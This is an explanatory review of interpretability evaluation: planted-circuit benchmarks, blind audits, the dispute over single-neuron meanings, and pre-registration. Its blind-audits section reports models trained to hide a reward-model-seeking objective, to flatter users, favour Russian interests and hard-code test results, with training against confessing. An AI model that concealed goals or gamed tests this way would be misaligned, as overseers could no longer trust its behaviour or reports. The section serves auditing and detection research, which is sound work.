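Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) wrote Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs use RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An operation that treats each position in the text separately becomes an MLP layer, and one that gathers information from other positions becomes an attention head.

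One of their programs calculates what share of the characters so far are "x", the task that Miller and colleagues used to show how a choice of ablation can create a dispute. On the input "xacx", the compiled network works like this:

| Input character | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it "x"? (MLP layer) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Share so far (attention head) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The network's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, and the other two each hold one of the two calculated values. The correct interpretation is therefore fully known, including where each value is stored.

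Trained networks are much messier than compiled ones, in which most weights and activations are zero and no features are in superposition. Lindner and colleagues made some of their compiled networks messier by training a projection that squeezed the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The compressed networks dropped features that the task didn't need and stored the less important ones in superposition. But compression leaves the network's structure unchanged, so any part that contained only zeros still does nothing.

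### Training a network to contain a circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) used the compiled programs as training targets. They assigned each step of a program to an attention head or MLP in a new transformer, then trained the transformer until swapping activations in those components had the same effect as swapping values in the program. An earlier version of this method tested only the assigned components, so the others could still affect the output.

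Suppose the target is 3x + 2. One part of the network computes 3x + 2, two others each compute x, and the output is the first part plus the second minus the third. The second and third parts cancel, so replacing the first part's value with its value from another input always gives the predicted result. But if a researcher runs the network on x = 1 and replaces only the second part's value with its value from x = 5, the output changes from 5 to 9. Gupta and colleagues added a penalty for such changes, so that swapping the value of a part outside the planned circuit should leave the output unchanged.

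Gupta and colleagues released 86 networks, 85 that follow compiled programs and one that follows a simplified version of the indirect object circuit. They trained the 16 networks in their main evaluation until every swap on held-out inputs, inside or outside the circuit, gave the right result. But setting parts outside the circuit to zero (zero ablation) still changed some outputs. They accept that the planted circuits may therefore not be entirely true, although many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

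The 16 networks allowed a direct comparison of methods that search for circuits automatically. ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) intervenes on each connection and discards those with little effect. Edge attribution patching (EAP) saves time by estimating each intervention's effect from the slope at the original activation. Suppose an activation that feeds into a ReLU is −1 on one prompt and 3 on another. Replacing −1 with 3 raises the ReLU's output from 0 to 3, but the slope at −1 is zero, so EAP predicts no effect. A variant, EAP-IG, averages the slope along the path from −1 to 3. The slope is 0 for the first quarter of the path and 1 for the rest, so the average is 0.75. Multiplying this by the change in activation, 4, gives the correct effect of 3.

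Gupta and colleagues tested each method on networks with planted circuits, scoring it by how reliably it ranked the true circuit's connections above the others. ACDC did significantly better than plain EAP and than subnetwork probing, which learns which parts it can switch off. ACDC and EAP-IG were statistically indistinguishable. In an earlier comparison that relied largely on circuits found by hand, ACDC and subnetwork probing had scored about the same.

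The difference may come partly from how the mechanisms were planted. Gupta and colleagues found unusually small gradients in their networks, perhaps because they had trained the networks to match the target perfectly. Small gradients put plain EAP and subnetwork probing at a disadvantage they might not have on an ordinary network.

### Scoring methods without a known answer

The true circuit of a natural network is unknown, so a benchmark has to score methods without it. *MIB* (the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) has two competitions, one for finding circuits and one for finding where a network stores a particular variable. Both use the same four tasks: indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters,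 Gemma-2 with 2 billion, Llama-3.1 with 8 billion, and one planted network of the InterpBench type.

The benchmark pairs each prompt with a fixed alternative that supplies the replacement activations. This removes one source of disagreement, since a circuit's score depends heavily on the ablation. Mueller and colleagues measure how strongly the circuit favors the right answer over the answer that fits the alternative prompt. They rescale this into a faithfulness score, as with the recovery score for activation patching, so that the fully ablated model scores 0 and the full model scores 1.

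Each method has to supply circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the connections upwards, and the benchmark plots faithfulness against size. The area under this curve is larger when the circuits perform the task well. The area between the curve and 1 measures how far the circuits differ from the model's behaviour, so a lower value is better.

Two methods can have the same area under the faithfulness curve but different distances from the model. Suppose one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.5 at sizes up to half the network and 1.5 beyond that, while another's match the model at every size. The area is 1 for both, but the distance is 0.5 for the first and 0 for the second. The distance is more relevant to a dispute about how a model works, because a circuit that outperforms the model is leaving something out.

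EAP-IG did best on average by both scores. The results for the indirect object task also allow a comparison between planted and natural networks:

| Method | Planted network: ranking of true connections (higher is better) | GPT-2: distance from model (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5: distance from model (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact intervention on each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
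| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| EAP with averages as replacements | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| EAP-IG, varying the inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, varying the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Exact intervention gave the best result on GPT-2 but did worse than random choice on the planted network. EAP with averages came second on the planted network but close to last among these methods on GPT-2. A researcher who picked a method by its score on the planted network could therefore have picked a poor one for GPT-2.

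This evidence is limited. There is only one planted network, and Mueller and colleagues ran the exact method on fewer examples because it is slow. The columns also measure different things. The mismatch could mean that planted circuits are unlike natural ones, or that a circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour without containing the right connections. Also measuring the distance from the model on the planted network would help distinguish between these explanations.

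The second competition shows more clearly that results are hard to interpret when nobody knows the mechanism. Mueller and colleagues tested the hypothesis that models add two-digit numbers by carrying a one. In one such test, a researcher runs the model on "17 + 25" but replaces the supposed carry with its value from "30 + 47", which has no carry. If the method has found the carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the best method overall, succeeded on 31% of these tests in Gemma, which was no better than chance, and on 52% in Llama, averaged over layers. Either the methods cannot find the carry or the models do not compute one in this form. Testing the methods on a network with a planted carry could show whether they can find it.

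SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons in this competition, in keeping with their weak results against simple baselines.

Later in 2025, the organisers opened the benchmark to other teams, and four teams submitted ten methods (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). Combining several circuit-finding methods helped, as did discarding connections whose effect changed sign between samples, but the best method depended on the score used. For finding variables, one team added non-linear steps to DAS. On Llama, this raised the success rate from 58% to 70% for the variable for the country a city belongs to.

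Arad and colleagues caution that such flexible methods can find variables the model does not contain, as Sutter and colleagues had shown. The planted network has a known answer that could have helped to check the new circuit-finding methods, but the results include no scores for those methods on that network.

### Blind audits

In a blind audit, researchers train a behaviour into a model and ask other people to find it without telling them what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran one at Anthropic in 2025. They trained a model to seek high scores from the reward model, the system that rates a language model's answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found it.

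SAE features were among the tools that led teams to the answer. The study also used methods that work on text alone. One was to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which may reveal things it has learned to hide when it answers as an assistant. With only four teams, it is hard to say how much any one tool contributed, and nobody can repeat the audit with the same people once they know the answer.

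In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could run the audit thousands of times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

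| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and many automatically written texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat and many automatically prompted user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and many answers with openings chosen in advance | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only text. Tools that read or change activations helped with some models and slightly hurt with others, depending on how the researchers had trained the models. The average success rate across tools was highest, at 51.3%, for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and then received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing it. For models that had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger kind, the average was 22.2%.

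A tool can find relevant evidence and still have a low success rate. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. SAE features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. In another case, SAE features about AI governance prompted the agent to ask about regulation, and its success rose from 1 run in 16 to 8. Two of the text-based tools succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same models.

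Blind audits resemble disputes between teams more closely than the other designs do, because people or agents have to turn evidence into a conclusion. But the researchers know only which behaviour they trained into the model, not which heads or neurons produce it. A successful audit therefore shows that a tool can help reveal what a model tends to do, but not that a proposed circuit for that behaviour is correct.

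### Are planted mechanisms too easy to find?

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by finetuning, or training an existing model further on a small, specialised set of texts. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this can leave marks that have little to do with the behaviour. They compared the activations of 33 finetuned models with those of the original models on the first few words of unrelated web pages. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the average difference translated into words such as "culinary". When the researchers added such a difference to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about baking cakes.

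An AI agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject of a model's training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying the details. A method can therefore do well on a model with a planted behaviour by detecting the training data, but a naturally learned behaviour may not reveal its training data in the same way. Mixing unrelated text into the training mostly removed the marks it left, though in some cases the model then learned the intended behaviour less well.

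In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether more realistic training makes a behaviour harder to find. They planted three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines in military contexts, in two small language models. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. In the most realistic method, they repeated a stage of the original model's training with some of the data altered, so that the model learned the habit along with everything else.

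One of their tests used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On average, these led to the right habit 41.1% of the time across the trained models, but only 10.8% for those trained with the realistic method. Habits were also harder to find when copied into a fresh model by training it on the answers of a model with the planted habit, with an average success rate of 16.3%.

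These results support the objection but don't provide a simple correction for it. The earlier study's remedy, mixing in unrelated data, lowered the oracles' accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The training methods also ranked differently for different habits and base models. All the models had about a billion parameters, so the pattern may differ in larger ones.

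Planted models can also be unnatural in ways that make them harder to interpret. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting a behaviour often damages a model's ordinary conversation and reasoning. In 19 models from the Szablewski study, the logit lens, which translates activations partway through a network into likely words, worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. They also retrained 80 models from another collection by a gentler method, and the logit lens tended to improve most where general ability had recovered most. These are correlations, so something else about the training may affect both a model's general ability and how well the logit lens works on it.

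This weakens a common defence of planted networks. Gupta and colleagues argue that their benchmark is a minimum test, because a method that fails on small networks with one simple circuit won't succeed on the largest language models. That would follow if planted networks were easier in every respect, but a damaged model can fail to show a behaviour that an undamaged one would show, and the small slopes in InterpBench may cause methods that work on ordinary networks to fail. Failure on a planted network is strong evidence against a method only if the way researchers planted the mechanism didn't contribute to the failure.

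There is some direct evidence that InterpBench's networks are realistic. Gupta and colleagues found that the weights of the InterpBench network they examined were distributed much more like those of an ordinary trained network than the weights of a compiled network were. When they removed the parts that ACDC rejected, accuracy also changed more like it did in ordinary networks than it did in compiled ones. This shows that ACDC treats InterpBench and ordinary networks similarly, but not that it finds the right circuit in the ordinary ones.

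Wang et al. suggest comparing a model with planted behaviour to the original on knowledge, conversation and reasoning before using it. They also recommend averaging the two models' weights, which recovers general ability but loses some of the planted behaviour. Sheshadri et al. and Szablewski et al. advise testing each method on models trained in several different ways, since nobody knows which way best resembles natural learning.

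### Planting both sides of a dispute

In most of these tests, researchers plant one mechanism in a network and check whether a method finds it. Researchers who disagree about which of two mechanisms a network uses also need to know how often the method reports one when the other is present.

Suppose two teams disagree about whether a network adds numbers by the Clock or the Pizza algorithm, and researchers build 50 networks that use the Clock and 50 that use the Pizza. A proposed test returns "Clock" for 45 of the Clock networks and 20 of the Pizza networks. If it then returns "Clock" for the disputed network, the odds in favour of the Clock rise by a factor of (45/50) / (20/50) = 2.25. Someone who began with even odds should now consider the Clock about 69% likely, which is not enough to end the argument. If the test had returned "Clock" for only one of the 50 Pizza networks, the factor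 would have been 45.

The calculation assumes that the test has the same error rates on the disputed network as on the networks with planted algorithms. Researchers could partly check this by planting each algorithm in several ways and seeing whether the rates stay the same. They would also need to plant mechanisms in finer detail than InterpBench does. Its training method assigns steps to whole attention heads and MLPs, but the rival accounts of group multiplication differ on what the neurons within a single layer do.

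## Why is it still disputed whether single neurons have single meanings?

Researchers know what the parts of a mechanism do if they planted it in the network themselves, but in an ordinary trained network they can disagree about what even one neuron means. They have argued for years over whether most neurons have a single meaning. The argument reopened in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata announced that he and his colleagues had misread the best-known example of a neuron with unrelated meanings, which he had helped to publish.

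### The cat-and-car neuron

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) tried to explain InceptionV1, a Google image classifier from 2014, by studying its neurons and the connections between them. This worked well for some neurons. A related article, *Curve Detectors*, examined images that activated the network's curve neurons to different degrees, including weakly, and concluded that any second function of these neurons would have to be rare.

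Other neurons responded to seemingly unrelated things. The most famous, labeled 4e:55, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. It became standard evidence that neurons are polysemantic, and papers on language models cited it alongside their own examples, such as a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network has too few neurons to give each feature its own. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts. One arrangement treats the two activations as coordinates and gives each concept its own direction, 72° from the next. Most of the directions then involve both neurons, so each neuron responds to several concepts. The directions also overlap, so a concept at full strength registers at about 0.31 (the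 cosine of 72°) along each neighbouring direction. This interference does little harm if the concepts rarely occur together. If the hypothesis is right, cats and cars share a neuron because they rarely appear together, and researchers can learn almost nothing from the pairing about how the network represents either one.

However, a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways such neurons can arise. In the simplest, the features are perpendicular but don't line up with the neurons. If one feature lies along (1, 1) and another along (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features, even though there are only as many features as neurons.

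*Zoom In* also described what seemed to be an example of superposition. A car feature fed into several neurons that otherwise detected dogs, and Olah and colleagues thought the network was storing the car feature across them so that later neurons could recover it. If networks worked this way, individual neurons were the wrong thing to study, and many researchers turned to SAEs. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that SAEs could split some of that network's polysemantic neurons into features with more uniform meanings. Superposition would explain this, but an SAE might also split a neuron that detects one general shape into features for the different kinds of object with that shape, because SAE training favours sparse descriptions whether or not the network uses them.

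### The V-shape reading

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata that the interpretability company Goodfire published on 15 October 2026, gives a different account of 4e:55. Cammarata had looked at the neuron's images hundreds of times before he asked what single thing they might have in common, and his answer was a V shape. A cat's face tapers to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. Round shapes suppress it.

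Cammarata calls the general pattern recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts responding to things related to its first trigger, and then to things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last triggers would think they were unrelated. Recursive generalization groups things because the network has learned some similarity between them, unlike superposition, which groups things because they are different enough not to interfere.

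He also withdraws his interpretation of the car and dog neurons. No later neuron uses the combination that supposedly stored the car, so he now regards the circuit as ordinary generalization. It was the only example he and Olah published, and he knows of no other.

The strongest experiment in the essay concerns the last layer of InceptionV1, where almost no neurons had been easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with architectural improvements developed since 2014 to help deep layers learn. The size and training data stayed the same, but 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret, so a shortage of neurons can't be the whole reason the original layer was hard to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks combine unrelated things when they have too few neurons, the small versions should have had many arbitrary mixtures. Instead,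 he found broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network has several. The experiment's weakness is that "easy to interpret" is a judgement, and Cammarata was looking for unifying descriptions.

Even if he is right about neurons, some superposition seems unavoidable elsewhere. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has four times as many neurons as output dimensions, so the neurons' output directions cannot all be perpendicular, and some must overlap.

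### From 1.7% to 90%

The figures that drew the most attention came from Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the model's neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

A neuron pole is one end of a neuron's range, positive or negative, as Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* explains. A neuron in a model like Qwen multiplies two numbers, a gate and a second value that can be positive or negative. Ignoring a small adjustment to the gate, if the gate is 2, a second value of 3 gives an activation of 6, and a second value of −3 gives −6. The neuron adds a fixed list of numbers to the residual stream in the first case and subtracts it in the second, so the two poles have opposite effects.

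Counting poles makes the result look cleaner than counting neurons would, because a neuron that is positive for one thing and negative for something unrelated counts as two poles with one job each. If a neuron's two poles were independent, a rate of 90% per pole would mean that 81% of neurons had one job at each pole, and some of those neurons would still have two unrelated jobs. One reasonable defence of counting poles is that later parts of the network can tell them apart by sign.

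The earlier figure came from an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI. It used language models to explain the neurons in GPT-2 XL and score the explanations, a method researchers also use on SAE features. 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata has since returned to GPT-2 XL.

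| Year | Model | What researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons with a sufficiently predictive explanation, out of 307,200 | 1.7% |
| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | about 70% |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles with one main job | about 90% |

The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, objects that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. The two figures differ in the model, the unit and the standard. Comparing the two GPT-2 XL figures removes the difference in model, and with a sample of 500 the sampling error is only about four percentage points. But the standard still differs. A person can recognise a neuron's one main meaning at once even when a short description of it predicts the neuron's exact activations poorly. Better tools and a looser standard could both have raised the number,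 and separating their effects would require scoring the new descriptions by the 2023 measure.

Cammarata acknowledges in a footnote that the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it, and on what counts as one thing. For example, one neuron in his audit activates most strongly for the Titanic, and more weakly for other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. The auditing tool also assigned this neuron some apparently unrelated roles, but these were often cases where the next word was "boat". The tool missed the connection because it looked only at the preceding text. In sets that he examined more closely, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures when counting strong activations, though he describes these samples as relatively small.

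### Nanda's objections and Cammarata's position

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, and he does not consider it a significant update to the big picture of interpretability. The objection is a serious one because an inventive enough person can find something in common between almost any two things. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic account of the essay, unintentionally illustrates this. It describes an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, among other things, all of which turn out to come from Italy. The list alone isn't enough to tell whether this is a real discovery about the neuron or a coincidence that someone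 noticed afterwards.

Cammarata thinks that when researchers call a neuron polysemantic, they have often not yet found a good explanation for it. He suggests trying to describe the neuron without using groups of nouns. He also thinks that whether a neuron has a single meaning matters less than it seems. In his view, a neuron with two or three related meanings should count as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, and researchers should ask what it lets through the network and what it blocks. This view is coherent, but it partly concedes Nanda's point, because it treats having "one main job" as different from having one meaning in the ordinary sense.

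Head Topics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. In the new version, Cammarata clarifies that neuron 4e:55 still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share. Both sides can therefore agree on what triggers the neuron, but they disagree about whether the V shape explains why.

Nanda's other objection would hold even if every neuron had a clear main job. Researchers can know some of what a neuron does without knowing all of it, and its effect depends on what it combines with. In his example, as summarized by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects forms part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. A perfect list of what each neuron means would not reveal the plan, so researchers would also have to explain how neurons work together in circuits.

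The essay's partial answer is that understanding accumulates. Once researchers know what most neurons do, each remaining explanation has to fit the ones around it, as in a crossword. Cammarata suspects that understanding a whole network may be easier than isolating one vague concept in it, such as deception. The most optimistic version of this view, which he calls highly speculative, is that studying neurons and circuits directly may be most of what interpretability needs.

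### What the November studies measured

The technical paper that the essay promised, and that critics had asked for, appeared on 10 November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only some of its parts for each word (a mixture-of-experts design). All five authors, including Cammarata, are from Goodfire, so the paper is a fuller case for the same side and not an independent check.

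Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, rather than asking whether the texts that activate it look alike. They grouped these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and in an appendix they describe a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for "tornado". A defender of recursive generalization might link the two words by their shared ending, "-ado", but a critic might reply that a shared ending does not make them one concept.

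To test how much the weak activations matter, they also ablated the weakest 92.2% of activations on each run, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. If the loss rose from 2.00 to 2.06, for example, the model would typically give the correct next word about 6% less probability, a small change considering how much they removed.

Finally, they had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested it in several ways:

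- A judge model with the description could tell whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- They replaced the neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, measured against the most that could be restored.
- They could use the description to write texts that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens.

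The last of these is impressive because a vague or accidental description would be unlikely to produce record activations. The first is weaker than it sounds, partly because random text is an easy comparison. For a neuron about the Titanic, most random passages have nothing to do with ships, and passages about other ships would be a harder test. Rare triggers are also a problem. If the neuron fires in 10 of 10,000 passages and the judge is wrong 5% of the time, whether or not the neuron fires, the judge would flag nine or ten of the right passages and about 500 wrong ones.

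The simulation covers only strong activations, where Tigges and colleagues find that descriptions are most precise. They defend this by arguing that the model depends most on strong activations. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) replies that the results of such tests depend heavily on the inputs researchers use. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behaviour in unseen situations. A loss averaged over ordinary text could rise by only 2.9% even if weak activations were essential in a few rare situations.

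Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, examined what neurons contribute to a model's output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. Its inputs suggest two unrelated meanings, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. An automated description of its inputs had not mentioned the name. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

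This supports Cammarata's view that researchers had looked at neurons in the wrong way, but it does not confirm his 90% figure, because the two studies measure different things. A neuron that always promotes "John" has a single meaning by Shone and Dunlap's standard, even if no short description covers every case where it does so.

### What experiments could decide

Part of the dispute is empirical, because superposition and recursive generalization lead to different predictions about which triggers share a neuron, and researchers could test several of them.

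| Experiment | Result that would favour related meanings | Result that would favour arbitrary packing |
|---|---|---|
| Show 4e:55 new V-shaped objects that are neither cats nor cars | It responds about as strongly as it does to cats and cars | It hardly responds |
| Show it cats and cars with the V shape removed | The response mostly disappears | The response stays strong |
| Retrain the network from other random starting weights | Similar things share a neuron again | The pairings change from run to run |
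| Look for later neurons that recover the car from the dog neurons | None do | Some do, and ablating the stored pattern harms car recognition |

The first two are the most useful for 4e:55, because "V shapes" and "cat faces or car fronts" predict much the same responses to ordinary photographs of cats and cars. The pool table and the bullet train already count in favour of the V shape. Cammarata's side would have a stronger case if it tested a large set of new images, chosen by someone who had not seen the neuron's responses, and reported weak responses as well as strong ones. The result could well be intermediate. If a plain V produced half the response that a cat does, for example, the V shape would be part of the explanation but not all of it.

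No experiment can decide whether cats and cars that share an outline are one concept or two. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that calling a neuron monosemantic or polysemantic can depend on this kind of choice. Researchers can still agree on a rule, for instance that several triggers count as one concept only if a single description predicts new responses better than a list of the known triggers does. The rule would need to limit the description's length, since "V shapes, but also round-faced cats" is really a list. It would also need to specify whether a neuron's meaning lies in what activates it or in what it does to the output, because the John neuron would be classified differently under each.

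Which standard is more useful depends on the task. Detecting when a model reads harmful text requires neurons with predictable inputs, while changing the model's behaviour requires neurons with predictable effects. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried both standards in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, choosing neurons by their inputs and their outputs. The neurons steered open models about as well as trained methods did. They generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

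## Would pre-registered and jointly designed experiments do better?

In the argument over single neurons, each side has mostly applied its own standard, and critics objected to the standards only after the results were public. Other sciences have ways of settling standards in advance. In pre-registration, researchers publish the hypothesis, test and analysis plan before they see the results. In a registered report, a journal also decides, before the results are known, whether to publish the study. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers with rival views design an experiment together and state what each view predicts.

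### What each practice is meant to prevent

*Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) explains how to pre-register studies of language-processing systems. The researcher fills in a form on a public website, such as the Open Science Framework, with the hypotheses, design, analysis and amount of data. The website records the date, and the researcher then follows the plan as closely as possible. The form includes the amount of data because researchers could otherwise keep collecting more until the results look right.

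Pre-registration is mainly meant to stop researchers from choosing their analysis after seeing the data. Suppose a claimed mechanism is absent, and each test for it has a 5% chance of finding it anyway. A researcher who tries 20 independent tests has a 64% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real analyses overlap, which lowers the risk, but interpretability researchers have far more than 20 to choose from. For the indirect object circuit alone, Mahale combined published choices of search objective, ablation, replacement prompts, metric, threshold, prompt wording and random seed into 18,480 analyses.

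Pre-registration does little about studies that nobody publishes. If twenty teams look for a mechanism that isn't there and one finds it by chance, readers may see only that team's paper. Registered reports, which the journal *Cortex* introduced in 2013 and more than 300 journals now offer, are meant to prevent this. *Practical routes to preregistration* describes the usual procedure:

1. The researchers submit their question, methods and analysis plan before collecting data.
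2. Reviewers judge whether the study could answer a question worth asking.
3. If so, the editor guarantees publication whatever the result, provided the researchers follow the plan.
4. The researchers run the study and add the results. They may include further analyses, but they need the editor's approval for even small changes to the plan.

A team could pre-register an ablation that its critics consider invalid and follow the plan exactly, but the result would not convince them. Adversarial collaboration addresses this by requiring both sides to accept the test before either knows the result.

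Pre-registration could have done little to settle the argument about subspace patching, because the researchers disagreed about what the measurements meant. A joint design would have helped more, because both sides would have had to decide in advance whether a direction that halves the logit difference but changes only 4% of predictions counts as a discovery.

### Pre-registration in interpretability research

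In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos argued that the field relied too much on intuition, and gave the study of single neurons as one example. They asked researchers to turn their intuitions into hypotheses that a test could refute. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) added that researchers should ask how likely such a test would be to fail if the mechanism were absent. Pre-registering a test doesn't help if the test would almost certainly succeed whether or not the mechanism is there.

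Several recent studies of networks' internals have pre-registered at least some of their analyses. The most elaborate is Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, which examines a mechanism involving parts of a simple recurrent network's state that stay the same whatever the input. Bugaud fixed a prediction and its thresholds, then tested it on 300 newly trained networks. At the cutoff chosen beforehand, 97.8% of the positive predictions were correct, and they included 92.0% of the actual positive cases. The same procedure rejected 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses. Readers who saw only the successful ones would overestimate how often such hypotheses are right.

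Registration also makes a surprising result easier to believe. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) studied a geometric property of sparse autoencoder features in Google's Gemma and found the reverse of what the researchers had set out to support. They had fixed the analysis and the smallest difference that would count in advance, so readers have less reason to suspect that they adjusted the analysis until they got a publishable result.

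Some results are neither clear successes nor clear failures. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), which studies which rules a network keeps during training, lists every registered prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable. A prediction is unscoreable if a check shows that the measurement or intervention didn't work. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), which looks for intermediate values inside language models, labels each analysis by how much the researchers had fixed in advance. One of its registered tests found a gain of 6.4 percentage points, short of the required 8.25, so the paper reports the result as unclear. Without the threshold, the gain could easily have been taken for a success. Another registered test examined an overlap that the researchers had measured after changing a digit in the prompt. Swapping a word produced 89% as much overlap and adding random noise produced 107%, so the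 effect wasn't specific to digits.

If two analyses lead to different circuits, pre-registering one ensures that the researcher chose it honestly, but not that it was a good choice. Mahale instead pre-registered a grid of 18,480 analyses and measured how often the choice of analysis changed the resulting claim. This "flip rate" was 0.73. It depends partly on how the study grouped circuits by size, which was also arbitrary, but ten other groupings, including one that ignored size, gave rates between 0.57 and 0.77. Rivals who can't agree on one analysis could likewise register a set of analyses that each side considers reasonable.

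AI agents that study circuits can follow part of this routine automatically. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), an agent must write down the expected result of a causal experiment before running it. If the hypothesis fails, the agent tries another. This is a sensible way to explore, but it makes the final success less convincing. If each wrong hypothesis has a 10% chance of passing, an agent that can try five of them has a 41% chance of accepting one. The explanation would need one more test on data the agent had not used.

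### Joint scrutiny without a joint design

No adversarial collaboration on a mechanistic interpretation is widely known, but researchers have tried looser arrangements. The machine learning conference NeurIPS held workshops on pre-registration in 2020 and 2021, where reviewers judged proposals before the experiments were run, much as they would for a registered report. The online journal *Distill*, which carried much of the early work on circuits, published a discussion of a 2019 paper on adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier), with critics' comments and the original researchers' replies. *Toy Models of Superposition*, the 2022 study that demonstrated superposition in very small networks, included comments from outside researchers, some of whom had replicated parts of it.

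Published comments are quick, and they put an objection where readers of the original claim will see it. But they are written after the experiment, too late to improve its design, and by then both sides know which interpretation of the results would suit them. In the dispute over subspace patching, the two groups read each other's drafts and still published opposite conclusions.

Researchers can also make a public bet, which requires both sides to accept a question, a deadline and a condition for winning. In 2023, the neuroscientist Christof Koch conceded a long-standing bet with the philosopher David Chalmers that researchers would have identified the neural basis of consciousness by then. Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* links the concession to the results of an adversarial collaboration between two leading theories. The bet had a clear outcome because it was only about whether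 anyone had identified the neural basis, but it was much harder to say what the experiment meant for either theory.

### Registered reports in psychology

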